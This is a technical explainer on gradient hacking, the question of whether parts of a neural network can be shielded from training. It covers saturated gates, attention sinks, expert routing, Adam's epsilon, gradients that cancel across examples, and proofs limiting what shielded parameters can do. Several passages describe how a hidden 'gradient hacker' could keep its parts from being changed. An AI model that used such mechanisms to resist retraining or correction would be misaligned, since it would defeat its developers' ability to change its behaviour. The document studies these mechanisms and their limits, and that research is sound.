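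Their theorem concerns yes-or-no functions of n input bits. If an algorithm can learn a class of such functions in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then one can construct a polynomial-size network that learns the same class under SGD with almost the same accuracy. The starting weights may depend on the algorithm, but not on which function in the class the network has to learn. A corollary covers many algorithms with a single network, given a limit on their running time and number of examples. This network runs every sufficiently short program and keeps the one that predicts best.

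The computing part of the network consists of logic gates like the one above, but with an activation function whose slope is exactly zero in the flat regions. The function outputs 2 when its input is above 3/2 and −2 when its input is below −3/2. Between −1 and 1 it outputs the cube of its input, and smooth curves join the pieces. The values 2 and −2 stand for 1 and 0. An AND gate has two incoming weights of 1 and a bias of −2, which gives these pre-activations:

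- both inputs 2: 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the gate outputs 2
- one input 2 and the other −2: 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so the gate outputs −2
- both inputs −2: −2 − 2 − 2 = −6, so the gate outputs −2

Every one of these lies in a flat region, so the gate's weights get a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the target, and meet the strict definition of shielded. The gate also passes no gradient back to earlier units. Abbe and Sandon show that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates keep this property as long as every input to the circuit is a valid bit.

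### How the network writes to its memory

A learning algorithm also has to store information from earlier examples. In this network, only the weights persist from one example to the next, so some of them have to change, but only when the algorithm requires it. Abbe and Sandon store each bit of memory in the sign of one weight. The signal from that weight can reach the output along two paths, and each path has a control unit that can close it.

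To close a path, the control unit outputs 2. Its connection to the path has a negative weight that exactly cancels the signal there, so the unit where they meet has a pre-activation of 0. The cube function and its slope are both 0 at that point, so the unit passes no signal forward and no gradient back. When both paths are closed, the memory weight does not change.

The control unit opens a path by outputting 0, which lets the signal reach the output and a gradient come back. Abbe and Sandon chose the learning rate and starting weights so that, if the network's answer is wrong, the update subtracts twice its value from each weight along the open path. A weight of w becomes −w, and the stored bit flips. One path is for when the network answers 1 but should have answered −1, and the other is for the reverse. If the answer is right, the output error is zero and no weight changes.

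The connection from the control unit to the path never changes either. When the control unit outputs 2, the slope after the connection is zero, and when it outputs 0, the connection's input is zero.

Another obstacle is that the network never receives the correct label as an input. The label affects only the output error, and so whether the weights change. Abbe and Sandon get around this with a random guess of the label. During the learning phase, the gates compute what the memory should contain if the guess is correct, and open the paths needed to write it. The network then outputs the opposite of the guess. If the guess was correct, this output is wrong and the update writes the new memory; otherwise the output is right and nothing changes. The network therefore learns from about half the examples, so it needs about twice as many as the original algorithm.

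For example, the network can learn a parity function, which multiplies together an unknown subset of n inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. It stores about 2n examples, until every possible input is a combination of the stored ones, and then uses linear algebra to work out the label of any new input. All of the linear algebra happens in gates whose weights never change.

### How realistic the construction is

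The network is far too large to build. Its memory needs at least 10⁷⁹ storage components, because the paths repeatedly cube a small signal and the output must sum a huge number of tiny contributions. The number is this large partly because of the choice of activation function. With a power of 11/9 instead of the cube, the minimum would be around 1,000.

The first version of the construction also relies on exact arithmetic. A closed path has a slope of zero only if the pre-activation is exactly 0, and small errors could compound until the stored weights changed completely. Abbe and Sandon therefore designed a second version that tolerates a small amount of noise in every weight at every step. Its activation function has a third flat region around 0, so a path can stay closed even when the terms in its pre-activation don't cancel exactly. The gates didn't need to change, because the magnitude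 of their pre-activations is at least 2 and only has to stay above 3/2.

Training on one example at a time is a more serious restriction. Suppose a batch contains two examples that open the same path, and the network gets one right and the other wrong. The average gradient is then half what a flip requires, so the update subtracts w instead of 2w and leaves the weight at 0, which is not a valid bit. The gates would still get no gradient from that batch, but on the next example they might read the damaged memory, and their pre-activations could then leave the flat regions.

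Abbe and Sandon also proved a limit that applies to any network and any starting weights. For gradient descent with noise of size σ and batches of m fresh examples,

chance of error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here J measures the total size of the gradients that the network would get if it trained on random labels. C measures how well one function from the class predicts another on average. For parities C is 2⁻ⁿ, because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. With n = 100 and very large batches, the last factor is about 0.00000003, so the network can do little better than guess unless J/σ is enormous. With a batch of one, that factor is at least 1 and the limit rules out little. A longer version of the paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), explains the limit intuitively. Gradient descent moves a network toward slightly altered versions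 of itself that correlate better with the target, and for a typical parity none of those versions correlates noticeably with the target.

The limit depends on noise as well as batch size. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that the deciding factor is the precision of the gradient calculations relative to the batch size, so finer precision can make up for a larger batch, at least in theory.

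Ordinary training would break the construction in other ways too. Momentum would keep moving a memory weight after it had flipped. Weight decay would gradually shrink the gates' weights, and shrinking them by a quarter would lower a pre-activation of 2 to 1.5, the edge of the flat region. Real networks also use different activation functions and start from random weights, whereas here a person chooses both in advance.

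Abbe and Sandon do not claim that the method is practical, and they expect random starting weights to make a large difference. They conjecture that, for several standard architectures, a randomly initialised network cannot learn a function in a reasonable number of steps if none of its units correlates with that function at the start. If they are right, such a network could not learn parities of many inputs, even though the hand-built network learns them from about 2n examples.

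## Multiplicative gates and the price of partial protection

The control units in Abbe and Sandon's network act as gates. Ordinary networks also contain gates, but training adjusts most of them. The simplest proposal in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* is to protect a subnetwork by multiplying its output by zero. If that zero is a trainable parameter, the protection can end after one update.

### One product, two gradients

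Suppose a network's output is ŷ = r + g × f, where f is the output of a subnetwork (the content), g is a gate and r is everything else the network computes. With the squared loss, the chain rule gives:

gradient for f = (ŷ − y) × g

gradient for g = (ŷ − y) × f

The weights inside the subnetwork get their gradients through f, so a gate at zero stops all their updates. But the gate's own gradient depends on the content, which may not be zero.

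For example, let g = 0, f = 2 and r = 0, with a target of 1, so that the error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows:

| Updates so far | Gate g | Content f | Error | Gradient for g | Gradient for f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2.012 | −0.356 | −0.717 | −0.114 |

The first update opens the gate, and the second changes the content. If training continues, the output settles at 1, with the gate near 0.49 and the content near 2.04. An initial error of +1 would have moved the gate to −0.2, which exposes the content to updates just as much.

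Some architectures use gates that block gradients only at the start of training. In *ReZero is All You Need*, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) gave each layer of a deep network a trainable gate that starts at zero, so at first the layer just passes its input along. The gradients for everything behind the gates are initially zero, but the first update moves the gates, and the layers then begin to learn. With these gates, Bachlechner and colleagues trained fully connected networks with up to 10,000 layers, and a 12-layer language model reached a given score 56% faster than without them.

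A trainable gate at zero has zero gradient for every possible target only if the content it multiplies is also zero on every training input. A closed gate on the output of a dead layer would therefore protect both the gate and the layer, but the layer was already contributing nothing.

### When a gate stays shut

A gate can also stay at zero because its gradients cancel out across the training set. Write e for the error on an example while the gate is closed. Opening the gate to a small value g changes the average loss by

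g × mean(e × f) + ½ × g² × mean(f²)

The gate's gradient at zero is mean(e × f). If this is zero, only the second term remains, and opening the gate in either direction makes the loss worse. If it is not zero, some value of g lowers the loss. The best one lowers it by a fraction ρ² of its current value, where

ρ = mean(e × f) / √(mean(e²) × mean(f²))

When the errors average zero, as they do once an output bias has adjusted, ρ has the same sign as the correlation between the content and the remaining error, and is zero exactly when that correlation is zero. So the gate stays shut only if the content is uncorrelated with the remaining error, in which case adding the content to the output cannot reduce the loss.

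Content that is useless in this sense may still be relevant to the task. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, in all four combinations equally often, and the target is x₁ × x₂. If the content is x₁ and the rest of the network outputs 0, then e × f = −x₂, which averages to zero, so the gate stays shut. If a developer changed the target to x₁, the average would become −1 and the gate would open. The gate is therefore not shielded, since its gradient is zero only for some targets.

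Even this arrangement is unsteady with small batches. The average of e × f over a batch is seldom exactly zero, so the gate fluctuates around zero and small gradients reach the content.

### Gates with a saturated or one-sided control

Saturation can protect the gate itself. If the gate g is a sigmoid of a trainable bias b, the gradient for b is the error times the content f times g(1 − g). At b = −10, g and g(1 − g) are both about 0.000045, so the content and the bias get very small gradients, but almost none of the content reaches the output. At b = 10, the bias is just as well protected, but g is almost 1, so the content gets nearly its full gradient.

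In practice, gates are often much less saturated. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly and uses sigmoid gates with a starting bias of −2, so each step initially keeps 88% of the previous state and takes 12% from the block. This helps gradients travel back through up to 16 steps, but the sigmoid still has about 42% of its maximum slope, so the gate can learn easily.

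Many language models use gated feed-forward layers, which compute two weighted sums of the same input, u and c, and output φ(u) × c. The weights behind c get a gradient proportional to φ(u), while those behind u get one proportional to φ′(u) × c. If φ is a ReLU, both gradients are zero when u is negative. Recent models commonly use the SiLU, u × σ(u), which is nearly flat only when u is strongly negative and the gate is closed. At u = −10 its value and slope are both close to zero, but at u = 10 its value is about 10 and its slope about 1. Gradient therefore reaches both sets of weights when a SiLU gate is open, so the gate cannot hold a protected bit as a sigmoid can.

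### Attention protects the choice but exposes the value

In an attention layer, the gates depend on the input and compete with one another. At each position in a text, an attention head scores the available positions, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the positions' values, which are vectors of numbers computed from their contents. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the gradients for every part of this calculation. For a single query, let wⱼ be the weight on position j, vⱼ its value and u the gradient for the head's output. Then:

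gradient for vⱼ = wⱼ × u

gradient for the score of j = wⱼ × (u·vⱼ − weighted average of u·v)

Suppose two positions have scores of 10 and 0 and values of 1 and −1, and u = 1. The weights are about 0.99995 and 0.000045. The gradients are about 0.00009 for the first score and −0.00009 for the second, so the choice of position is well protected. But the gradient for the first value is 0.99995, almost all of u. The gradient for the second value is only 0.000045, because its weight is so small.

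The protection extends to the weights that produce the queries and keys, since their gradients from this head pass through the scores. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) identified this as an obstacle to learning, and *Echo* (2026) gives an exact formula in which the query's gradient vanishes as attention concentrates. As with the AND gate, a saturated head can still carry information, because it can attend to different positions on different inputs. Training can then change what the head retrieves from a position more easily than it can change which position the head attends to.

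It is harder to tell how much of this protection occurs in large models. *LASER* (2024) found that during the pretraining of a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below 0.0000001. The first figure does not show that the heads were saturated, since a head that spread its attention evenly over 2,000 positions would give each a weight of 0.0005. Evenly spread attention could not explain the second figure at ordinary text lengths, but a tiny weight on one position doesn't prove that the head concentrates its attention on another. *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (Wang, 2025) studied fine-tuning in the much smaller BERT-base and found layers where concentrated attention coincided with a steep fall in gradients.

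Some attention heads learn to become nearly inactive by putting most of their attention on a special token, often the first in the text, whose value vector is close to zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) explains this as a feedback loop. When a head's output would make a prediction worse, training moves its attention toward tokens with small value vectors. The extra attention gives those vectors larger gradients, which shrink them further. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head hardly affected performance.

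An attention sink can act as a learned version of multiplying by zero. On inputs where the head is off, the values of tokens other than the sink get very little gradient from the head and have very little effect on its output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reproduced this behaviour in a single attention head trained to suppress its output on flagged inputs. On unflagged inputs, the head is active and its values are exposed to gradient again.

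### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer uses gates that close completely. It replaces one feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token (a word or part of a word) and runs only the top few. The layer multiplies each of their outputs by a routing weight and adds the results. Unselected experts get no gradient from that token. If the router never selects an expert during training, all of that expert's weights keep a gradient of zero, and it never affects the output.

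Ordinary training does little to reopen such a gate. Choosing the top few experts is a step function, and according to *ProbMoE* (2026), conventional training treats the chosen set as fixed during the backward pass. The router is therefore trained only through the weights of the experts it selected and rarely selects other sets, which can worsen the neglect of some experts. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes an alternative that selects experts as usual but backpropagates as though no selection had taken place, so gradients reach every expert's routing weight.

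Without intervention, models tend to collapse to using a few experts and leave the rest undertrained (*RouterInterp*, 2026). Developers usually counter this by adding a loss that encourages even use. This loss can push the router to send tokens to a neglected expert, whose weights then start to receive gradients.

When a layer uses only one expert per token, the router can be completely shielded from the prediction loss. This happens if the layer discards every score except the highest and then applies a softmax to what remains. The remaining weight is always 1, so the prediction loss gives the router no gradient, while the selected expert gets its full gradient. Designers avoid this by leaving out the softmax when only one expert is active, as *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains.

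### How much influence protection costs

A gate fixed at 0.01 passes 1% of the content and 1% of the gradient. A leaky ReLU with a negative-side slope of 0.01 does the same to negative inputs. At a pre-activation of −3, it outputs −0.03, and its incoming weights get 1% of the gradient they would get at +3 for the same error.

With plain gradient descent, a gate value of 0.01 makes each update to the content 100 times smaller and then reduces that update's effect on the output by another factor of 100. The output therefore changes 10,000 times more slowly than it would with the gate fully open. Agarwal and colleagues found the same squared relationship in attention for a value that mainly serves one query. However, the content also contributes 100 times less to the output, so relative to that contribution, the change is only 100 times slower.

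The subnetwork could make up for the gate by producing outputs 100 times larger. If the gate is fixed, this preserves the subnetwork's full influence but still slows learning. 0.01 × W × x with W = 100 computes the same function as w × x with w = 1, but plain gradient descent changes that function 10,000 times more slowly. Under the general rule for such rescaling in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), gradient descent needs a learning rate 10,000 times higher to cancel the effect of the 0.01, and the Adam optimiser needs one 100 times higher. Adafactor needs no change because it scales its steps to the size of the parameters.

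A trainable gate would undo the protection. The product of the gradients for the gate g and the content f is error² × g × f, so for the same contribution g × f, making the content's gradient 100 times smaller makes the gate's gradient 100 times larger. With g = 0.01, f = 100 and an error of 1, the content's gradient is 0.01 and the gate's is 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, one update would change the gate by 10, a thousand times its original value.

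A saturated bit gives a much better tradeoff between protection and influence. In the next table, influence is how much the output can vary, and both columns are percentages of the values for an unprotected unit with a slope of 1.

| Mechanism | Influence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gate of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Leaky ReLU, negative side | 1% | 1% |
| Sigmoid switching between z = −5 and 5 | 98.7% | 0.66% |
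| Sigmoid switching between z = −10 and 10 | 99.99% | 0.0045% |

In exchange, the sigmoid can pass on only one bit, whereas the fixed gate can pass on a graded value.

### How long a saturated unit lasts

Suppose a sigmoid unit has a bias b of 5 or 10 and training pushes constantly to switch it off. Let the gradient for b be 1 × σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), where the 1 is the constant push, and let the learning rate be 0.01. Each step of plain gradient descent lowers b by 0.01 times the slope, so lowering it by one unit takes about 100/slope steps. The reciprocal of the slope is

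1/[σ(b)(1 − σ(b))] = e^b + 2 + e^(−b)

Adding this up from b = 0 to a starting value B gives the escape time:

steps ≈ 100 × (e^B − e^(−B) + 2B)

For B = 5 this is about 16,000 steps, and for B = 10 it is about 2.2 million. Lowering the bias from 10 to 9 takes about 1.4 million of those 2.2 million steps.

### Adam takes full-sized steps

Large language models usually train with Adam or a close variant of it, which rescales each parameter's update:

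step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *EAdam Optimizer* (2020) gives the usual defaults as 0.001 for the learning rate and 10⁻⁸ for ε. If the gradient keeps the same sign and changes slowly, m and √v are almost equal in size, so each step is about as large as the learning rate even when the gradient is small.

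At a learning rate of 0.001, a bias of 5 therefore reaches 0 in about 5,000 steps and a bias of 10 in about 10,000. The escape time now grows in proportion to the depth of saturation instead of exponentially. These figures assume that Adam's averages keep up with the gradient. By default, its average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, so it lags as the gradient grows during the escape. The steps are then larger than the learning rate, and the two escapes take only about 3,000 and 5,000 steps.

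Adam moves a parameter less when its gradients often change sign, because they partly cancel in m, the running average of gradients, but not in v, the running average of their squares. A small steady gradient combined with random variation 100 times larger would move the parameter by only about 1% of the learning rate per step on average. Adam cannot rescale a gradient that has always been exactly zero, because m is also zero.

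For example, each token in a language model's vocabulary has an input embedding, which the model uses when the token appears, and an output embedding, which it uses to score the token as a possible next one. In models that keep these embeddings separate, the input embedding of a token that never appears in the training text gets no gradient. But the softmax still gives the token a small probability at every position, and training pushes that probability down, so its output embedding gets a small gradient in a fairly consistent direction.

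In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) studied existing language models as they trained on new material such as Korean text. In five models with separate input and output embeddings, Adam's v was still exactly zero at the end for between 35% and 51% of the input-embedding parameters, but for none of the output-embedding parameters. Adam had turned the tiny gradients for the output embeddings into nearly full-sized steps, which damaged what the models had learned before. Freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five of the settings, and the models learned the new material at least as well.

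### What epsilon protects

Adam stops enlarging a gradient once it falls to around ε. With a steady gradient of size G, each step is the learning rate times G/(G + ε). When G is far below ε, this is close to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001/ε. For the sigmoid with a push of 1, the escape time becomes

steps ≈ 1,000 × [B + ε × (e^B − e^(−B) + 2B)]

The next table compares this with plain gradient descent, ignoring the lag in Adam's averages.

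| Starting bias | Gradient descent | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 15 | 330 million | 15,000 | 340,000 |
| 20 | 49 billion | 25,000 | 49 million |

A large ε can therefore restore much of the protection that Adam removes. Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which cut the median parameter's step there to less than a thousandth of its normal size. Forgetting fell by 39% to 68% across seven settings, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned the new material as well as before.

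The arithmetic can overstate how much ε protects, because it takes the gradients as given. In *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, Kyo (2026) followed the output embedding of one rare token in a small transformer. Kyo first calculated how far the embedding would have moved with the same gradients and a larger ε, then retrained the network with that ε. In the main test, when ε was 10,000 times larger, the embedding moved 8.9 to 11.4 times further than predicted. When ε was 1,000 times larger, it moved more than three times further than predicted, just inside the fourfold tolerance Kyo had set in advance. One possible reason is that a parameter that moves less corrects less of the error, so the push on it lasts longer. The escape times above already allow for this, because they assume a constant push.

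Epsilon matters more in large models, where individual parameters often have smaller gradients. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that, in a model with 4.8 billion parameters and a high learning rate, typical gradients fell to about 10⁻⁸ and the updates became small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) imitated a further increase in model size by raising ε, and both the router and the rest of the network learned less as updates began to vanish.

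Developers generally treat this as a fault to correct. *Don't be lazy* (2025) recommends shrinking ε as a network gets wider and deeper, and *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) recommends shrinking it in proportion to 1/width for the input embeddings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that lowering ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ for the OLMo 2 language models allowed larger updates early in training and faster learning.

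*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) found similar results for every ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁵, but much worse ones at 10⁻³. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), performance got worse at 10⁻⁴, especially in the wider of two networks. An ε large enough to protect many parameters is therefore likely to slow learning noticeably, which gives developers a reason to lower it. They might not notice if only a few unimportant parameters were protected.

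### Flat regions and better optimisers

Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's sceptical post on gradient hacking, accepts that a gradient hacker might survive a whole training run in a very flat region of the loss, but argues that better preconditioning would remove this protection. Preconditioning rescales updates to account for how steep or flat the loss is in different directions. Adam does a simple version of this for each parameter separately. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes.

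Deep in the flat region of a saturated sigmoid, for example, the slope and curvature shrink at the same rate, so their ratio is about 1 in size. A method that divided the gradient by the size of the curvature would lower the bias by about one unit per step, and a bias of 10 would reach 0 in about ten steps.

Kyo (2026), in *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε*, found a similar gap between Adam and second-order methods on a problem without a neural network. The task was to recover a hidden matrix from measurements that barely depended on some of its rows. Adam stalled, and lowering ε below about 10⁻⁸ did not help. Kyo's explanation is that parameters in steep directions keep oscillating, and some of that movement leaks into the gradients for the flat directions. This keeps √v far above ε there, so the steps remain small.

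Kyo then took 12 runs that had stalled after 60,000 steps, with errors between 5% and 22%, and continued them with methods that use curvature. L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients, solved 11, and a damped Gauss–Newton method solved all 12. The problem had only 32 unknowns, so the Gauss–Newton method could use a full 32 × 32 matrix of curvatures. For a model with a billion parameters, the same matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries, so a developer would have to use an approximation, which might leave some flat directions protected.

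## The argument that a protected parameter cannot affect behaviour

In most of the mechanisms so far, the more a parameter is protected, the less it influences the network's output. A dead unit protects its weights completely but contributes nothing. This suggests a rule that if training cannot change a parameter, the parameter cannot affect the network's behaviour. The saturated AND gate looks like a counterexample, since its weights barely move while its output depends on the input. Whether it is one depends on exactly what the rule claims.

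### Three premises

A careful version of the argument has three premises:

1. A parameter's update is proportional to the average, over the training examples, of output error times local sensitivity.
2. For the update to be zero whatever the target, the sensitivity must be zero on every training input.
3. If the sensitivity is zero throughout a connected region of parameter values, the output on the training inputs is constant across that region.

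It follows that, within the region, the parameter's exact value makes no difference to the network's behaviour on the training inputs.

The second premise follows from the definition of a shielded parameter. If the sensitivity were nonzero on any example, some choice of targets would give the parameter a nonzero gradient.

For a classifier with a softmax output, the requirement is slightly weaker. If a developer changes one image's label from cat to dog, the gradient changes by the parameter's effect on the cat score minus its effect on the dog score, divided by the number of examples. A shielded parameter must therefore shift all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged.

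### A loophole at kinks

The first premise assumes that backpropagation computes true slopes. A stop-gradient breaks this assumption on purpose, but it can also fail by accident at the kink of a ReLU, where software uses a slope of 0 by convention. Consider this function of a parameter w:

ReLU(w − 3) − ReLU(3 − w) + 3

The function 3 + ReLU(w − 3) − ReLU(3 − w) equals w for every value of w, so its true slope is 1 everywhere. But when w is 3, both ReLUs are at their kinks, and the computed gradient is zero for any target. The parameter then stays at 3 and the function outputs 3, even though any other value of w would give a different output. If a programmer had written the function as w, the computed slope would have been 1. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) explains that the result of automatic differentiation depends on how a function is written, and that at kinks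 it need not match any of the classical generalisations of the derivative.

The loophole protects only isolated values, because at w = 3.0001 the gradient is normal again. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2019) proves this more generally. For continuous functions built from the usual components, backpropagation returns the true gradient except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. The computed gradient also obeys the chain rule at almost every point of any reasonably well-behaved path through parameter space, so if it were zero all along such a path, the output would be constant there. A parameter at a kink would therefore need to stay at one exact value, and a little momentum or weight decay could move it away.

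### Gradients that cancel across examples

A gradient can also be zero because different examples push the parameter in opposite directions. Suppose a bias has a sensitivity of 1 on two examples, and the errors are 0.5 and −0.5. The average gradient is zero, although the bias affects the output on both examples. In his sceptical post, Millidge accepts that a gradient hacker could in theory exploit this by increasing the loss on some examples in a batch and decreasing it on others, so that the updates to its core parts cancel out. He thinks this is the only one of the practical weaknesses he lists that would be hard to detect.

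But this protection depends on the target. If the first target rises by 0.2, the first error falls to 0.3 and the average gradient becomes −0.1.

With more examples, the errors can change in more ways and still cancel. The gradient is zero whenever the list of errors is perpendicular to the list of sensitivities, so with a million examples there are 999,999 independent ways to change the errors without moving the parameter. Random changes to the targets also have little effect, since noise of size 1 on a million targets gives a gradient of only about a thousandth of the typical sensitivity. However, a developer who trains a network to stop a behaviour changes the targets systematically on the inputs where the behaviour occurs. If a parameter is responsible for that behaviour, the new errors are likely to align with its sensitivities.

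For the parameter to stay fixed, the gradients from individual examples would also have to cancel within each batch. If half of the examples give a gradient of 1 and half give −1, the average over a random batch of 64 typically has a magnitude of about 0.125. The parameter would therefore keep moving back and forth even though its gradient over the whole training set is zero.

Partial cancellation is common in ordinary training. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and estimated how much the gradients from individual tokens opposed one another. For each parameter, their measure is

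1 − |sum of the gradients| / sum of the |gradients|

This measure is 0 if every token pushes the parameter the same way and 1 if the pushes cancel completely. Its average over parameters was already high at the start of training and peaked at about the time the loss stopped falling quickly. Over that period, the same measure applied to changes in each token's loss rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone made the overall improvement ten times slower.

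These parameters are not shielded. At a value of 0.95, the net push on a parameter is 5% of the total. If about half of the tokens push it one way and a developer kept only those, the average gradient would be about 20 times larger.

The balance can break down even when the training data stay the same. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, tracked the loss on each training image as an image classifier learned. One of their examples is a bright blue sky, which usually appears behind a plane but sometimes behind other things. Pictures of planes strengthen the network's association between sky and planes, and the other pictures with sky weaken it. Early in training, the network settled in a narrow valley of the loss where these two effects balanced. Later it began to swing from side to side, so the loss rose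 on one group and fell on the other, then the reverse. The swings grew until the overall loss spiked. They found similar patterns in several other image classifiers and in language models.

The valley becomes unstable because the network responds more and more strongly to the sky. In a toy version, every picture with sky has a feature of strength a, and the network's output is a × w. Half the pictures have a target of 1 and half have a target of −1. At w = 0, their gradients are −a and a, which cancel. Away from zero, the average gradient is a²w, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 − 0.1a². If a is 4, the factor is −0.6 and w returns to zero. If a grows to 5, the factor is −1.5, so any small deviation changes sign and grows by 50% at every step.

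### Plateaus with different outputs

The third premise is a theorem of calculus. If a function's slope is zero at every point of an interval, the mean value theorem implies that the function is constant there, and the same holds for connected open regions in higher dimensions. Semmes (2010), in *Calculus, fractals, and analysis on metric spaces*, discusses an exception. Hassler Whitney constructed a smooth function on the plane whose gradient is zero at every point of a connected curve, but whose value changes along the curve. The curve has to be extremely jagged, because the function would be constant along it if its length were finite.

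Whitney's exception also needs a function that has first derivatives but lacks continuous second derivatives. Neural networks with kinks are not smooth everywhere either, but they are too regular in other ways to behave like this. According to *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018), if a continuous function can be split into suitably smooth pieces that fit together well, the set of values it takes at its critical points has zero total length. ReLU networks are functions of this kind. Such a function must be constant on any connected set of critical points, because if it varied there, it would take a whole interval of values.

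There is also a version for partial shielding. If the sensitivity never exceeds k in size over an interval, moving the parameter a distance d across it changes the output by at most k × d. For a sigmoid with a bias between 10 and 20 and no other input, k is 0.000045, so the output can change by at most 0.00045 over the whole interval. (It actually changes by about a tenth of that.)

All of this concerns a single connected region. A parameter can have several plateaus with different outputs, separated by steep parts. The AND gate had two incoming weights of 20 and a bias of −30. Changing only the bias gives four different functions:

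| Bias | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | always 0 |
| −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |
| −10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always 1 |

The outputs in the table are rounded. At each of these four biases, the slope of the sigmoid is at most 0.000045 on every input. Moving the bias from −30 to −29 or −31 changes no output by more than 0.0001, but moving it to −10 turns AND into OR. So the gate's behaviour depends on which plateau the bias is on, and hardly at all on the bias's exact value within that plateau. With an activation function that is exactly flat in the right places, such as the one Abbe and Sandon used, the sensitivity on each plateau can be exactly zero.

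The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one usually drawn from it. A shielded parameter cannot store a finely graded number that affects the training outputs, but it can still store a choice among a few options. The argument also does not cover inputs outside the training data, where a parameter with zero sensitivity in training may have a large effect.

### Several parameters at once

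The argument so far covers one parameter at a time. It can be extended using a table of sensitivities with one row for each training input and one column for each parameter. A shielded parameter has a column of zeros. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) uses the rank of such a table to define the number of independent parameter changes that affect the network's outputs. This number can be smaller than the number of parameters even if no column is all zeros, because changes to different parameters can offset one another.

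Suppose the output is v × ReLU(w × x), with w = 2, v = 3 and a single training input x = 1. The output is 6, and it stays at 6 if w doubles and v halves. But the output's sensitivity to w is 3 and its sensitivity to v is 2, so neither weight is shielded.

With very small steps, gradient descent still keeps w² − v² constant whatever the target, because w changes at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to w. Here w² − v² is −5, and it remains −5 when training toward a target of 1 takes w to about 0.44 and v to about 2.28. But as long as the unit stays active, the output depends on the product of the weights, and the same product can occur with any value of w² − v². This protected quantity therefore has no effect on the output by itself, although it does affect how fast the weights learn.

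### Two copies of the same circuit

A commenter on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested that a network could contain two separate pieces of logic, each enough to produce a gradient hacker's intended output. Changing any single weight in one piece would not change the output, because the other piece would still produce it. The gradient for every weight in both pieces should then be close to zero.

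Someone replied that gradient descent changes weights simultaneously, so it could update both pieces together. The commenter answered that a weight's gradient is still zero if changing that weight alone would not affect the loss. That is correct, because each component of a gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Someone then asked what the gradient of min(x, y) is.

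The minimum behaves like a redundant pair in only one direction. When x and y are both 1, raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 1, but lowering either one alone reduces it. When the inputs are tied, software may assign the full slope of 1 to one of them or split it equally. Suppose the target is 2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the software assigns the full slope to x. The first update raises x to 1.1, which leaves the minimum at 1. Now y is smaller, so the second update raises y to 1.1 and the minimum rises too. If the software splits the slope, each update raises both inputs by about 0.05. Redundancy therefore slows training here without preventing it, since in both cases the output rises about half as fast as it would with a single copy.

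Leogao then gave a general proof. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two copies, and let the rest of the network combine them into y = C(f₁, f₂). Assume that C is continuous and has well-defined slopes except at a countable set of points. The proof goes as follows:

1. For the copies to be protected whenever they agree, both slopes of C must be zero there. So ∂C/∂f₁ = ∂C/∂f₂ = 0 wherever f₁ = f₂.
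2. For the copies to matter when they agree, C must give different results for at least two agreed values. So there are numbers p and q for which C(p, p) ≠ C(q, q).
3. Let g(t) = C(t, t), the combined output when both copies output t.
4. By the chain rule, the slope of g is ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂, which is 0 for every t.
5. So g is constant and C(p, p) = C(q, q), which contradicts step 2.

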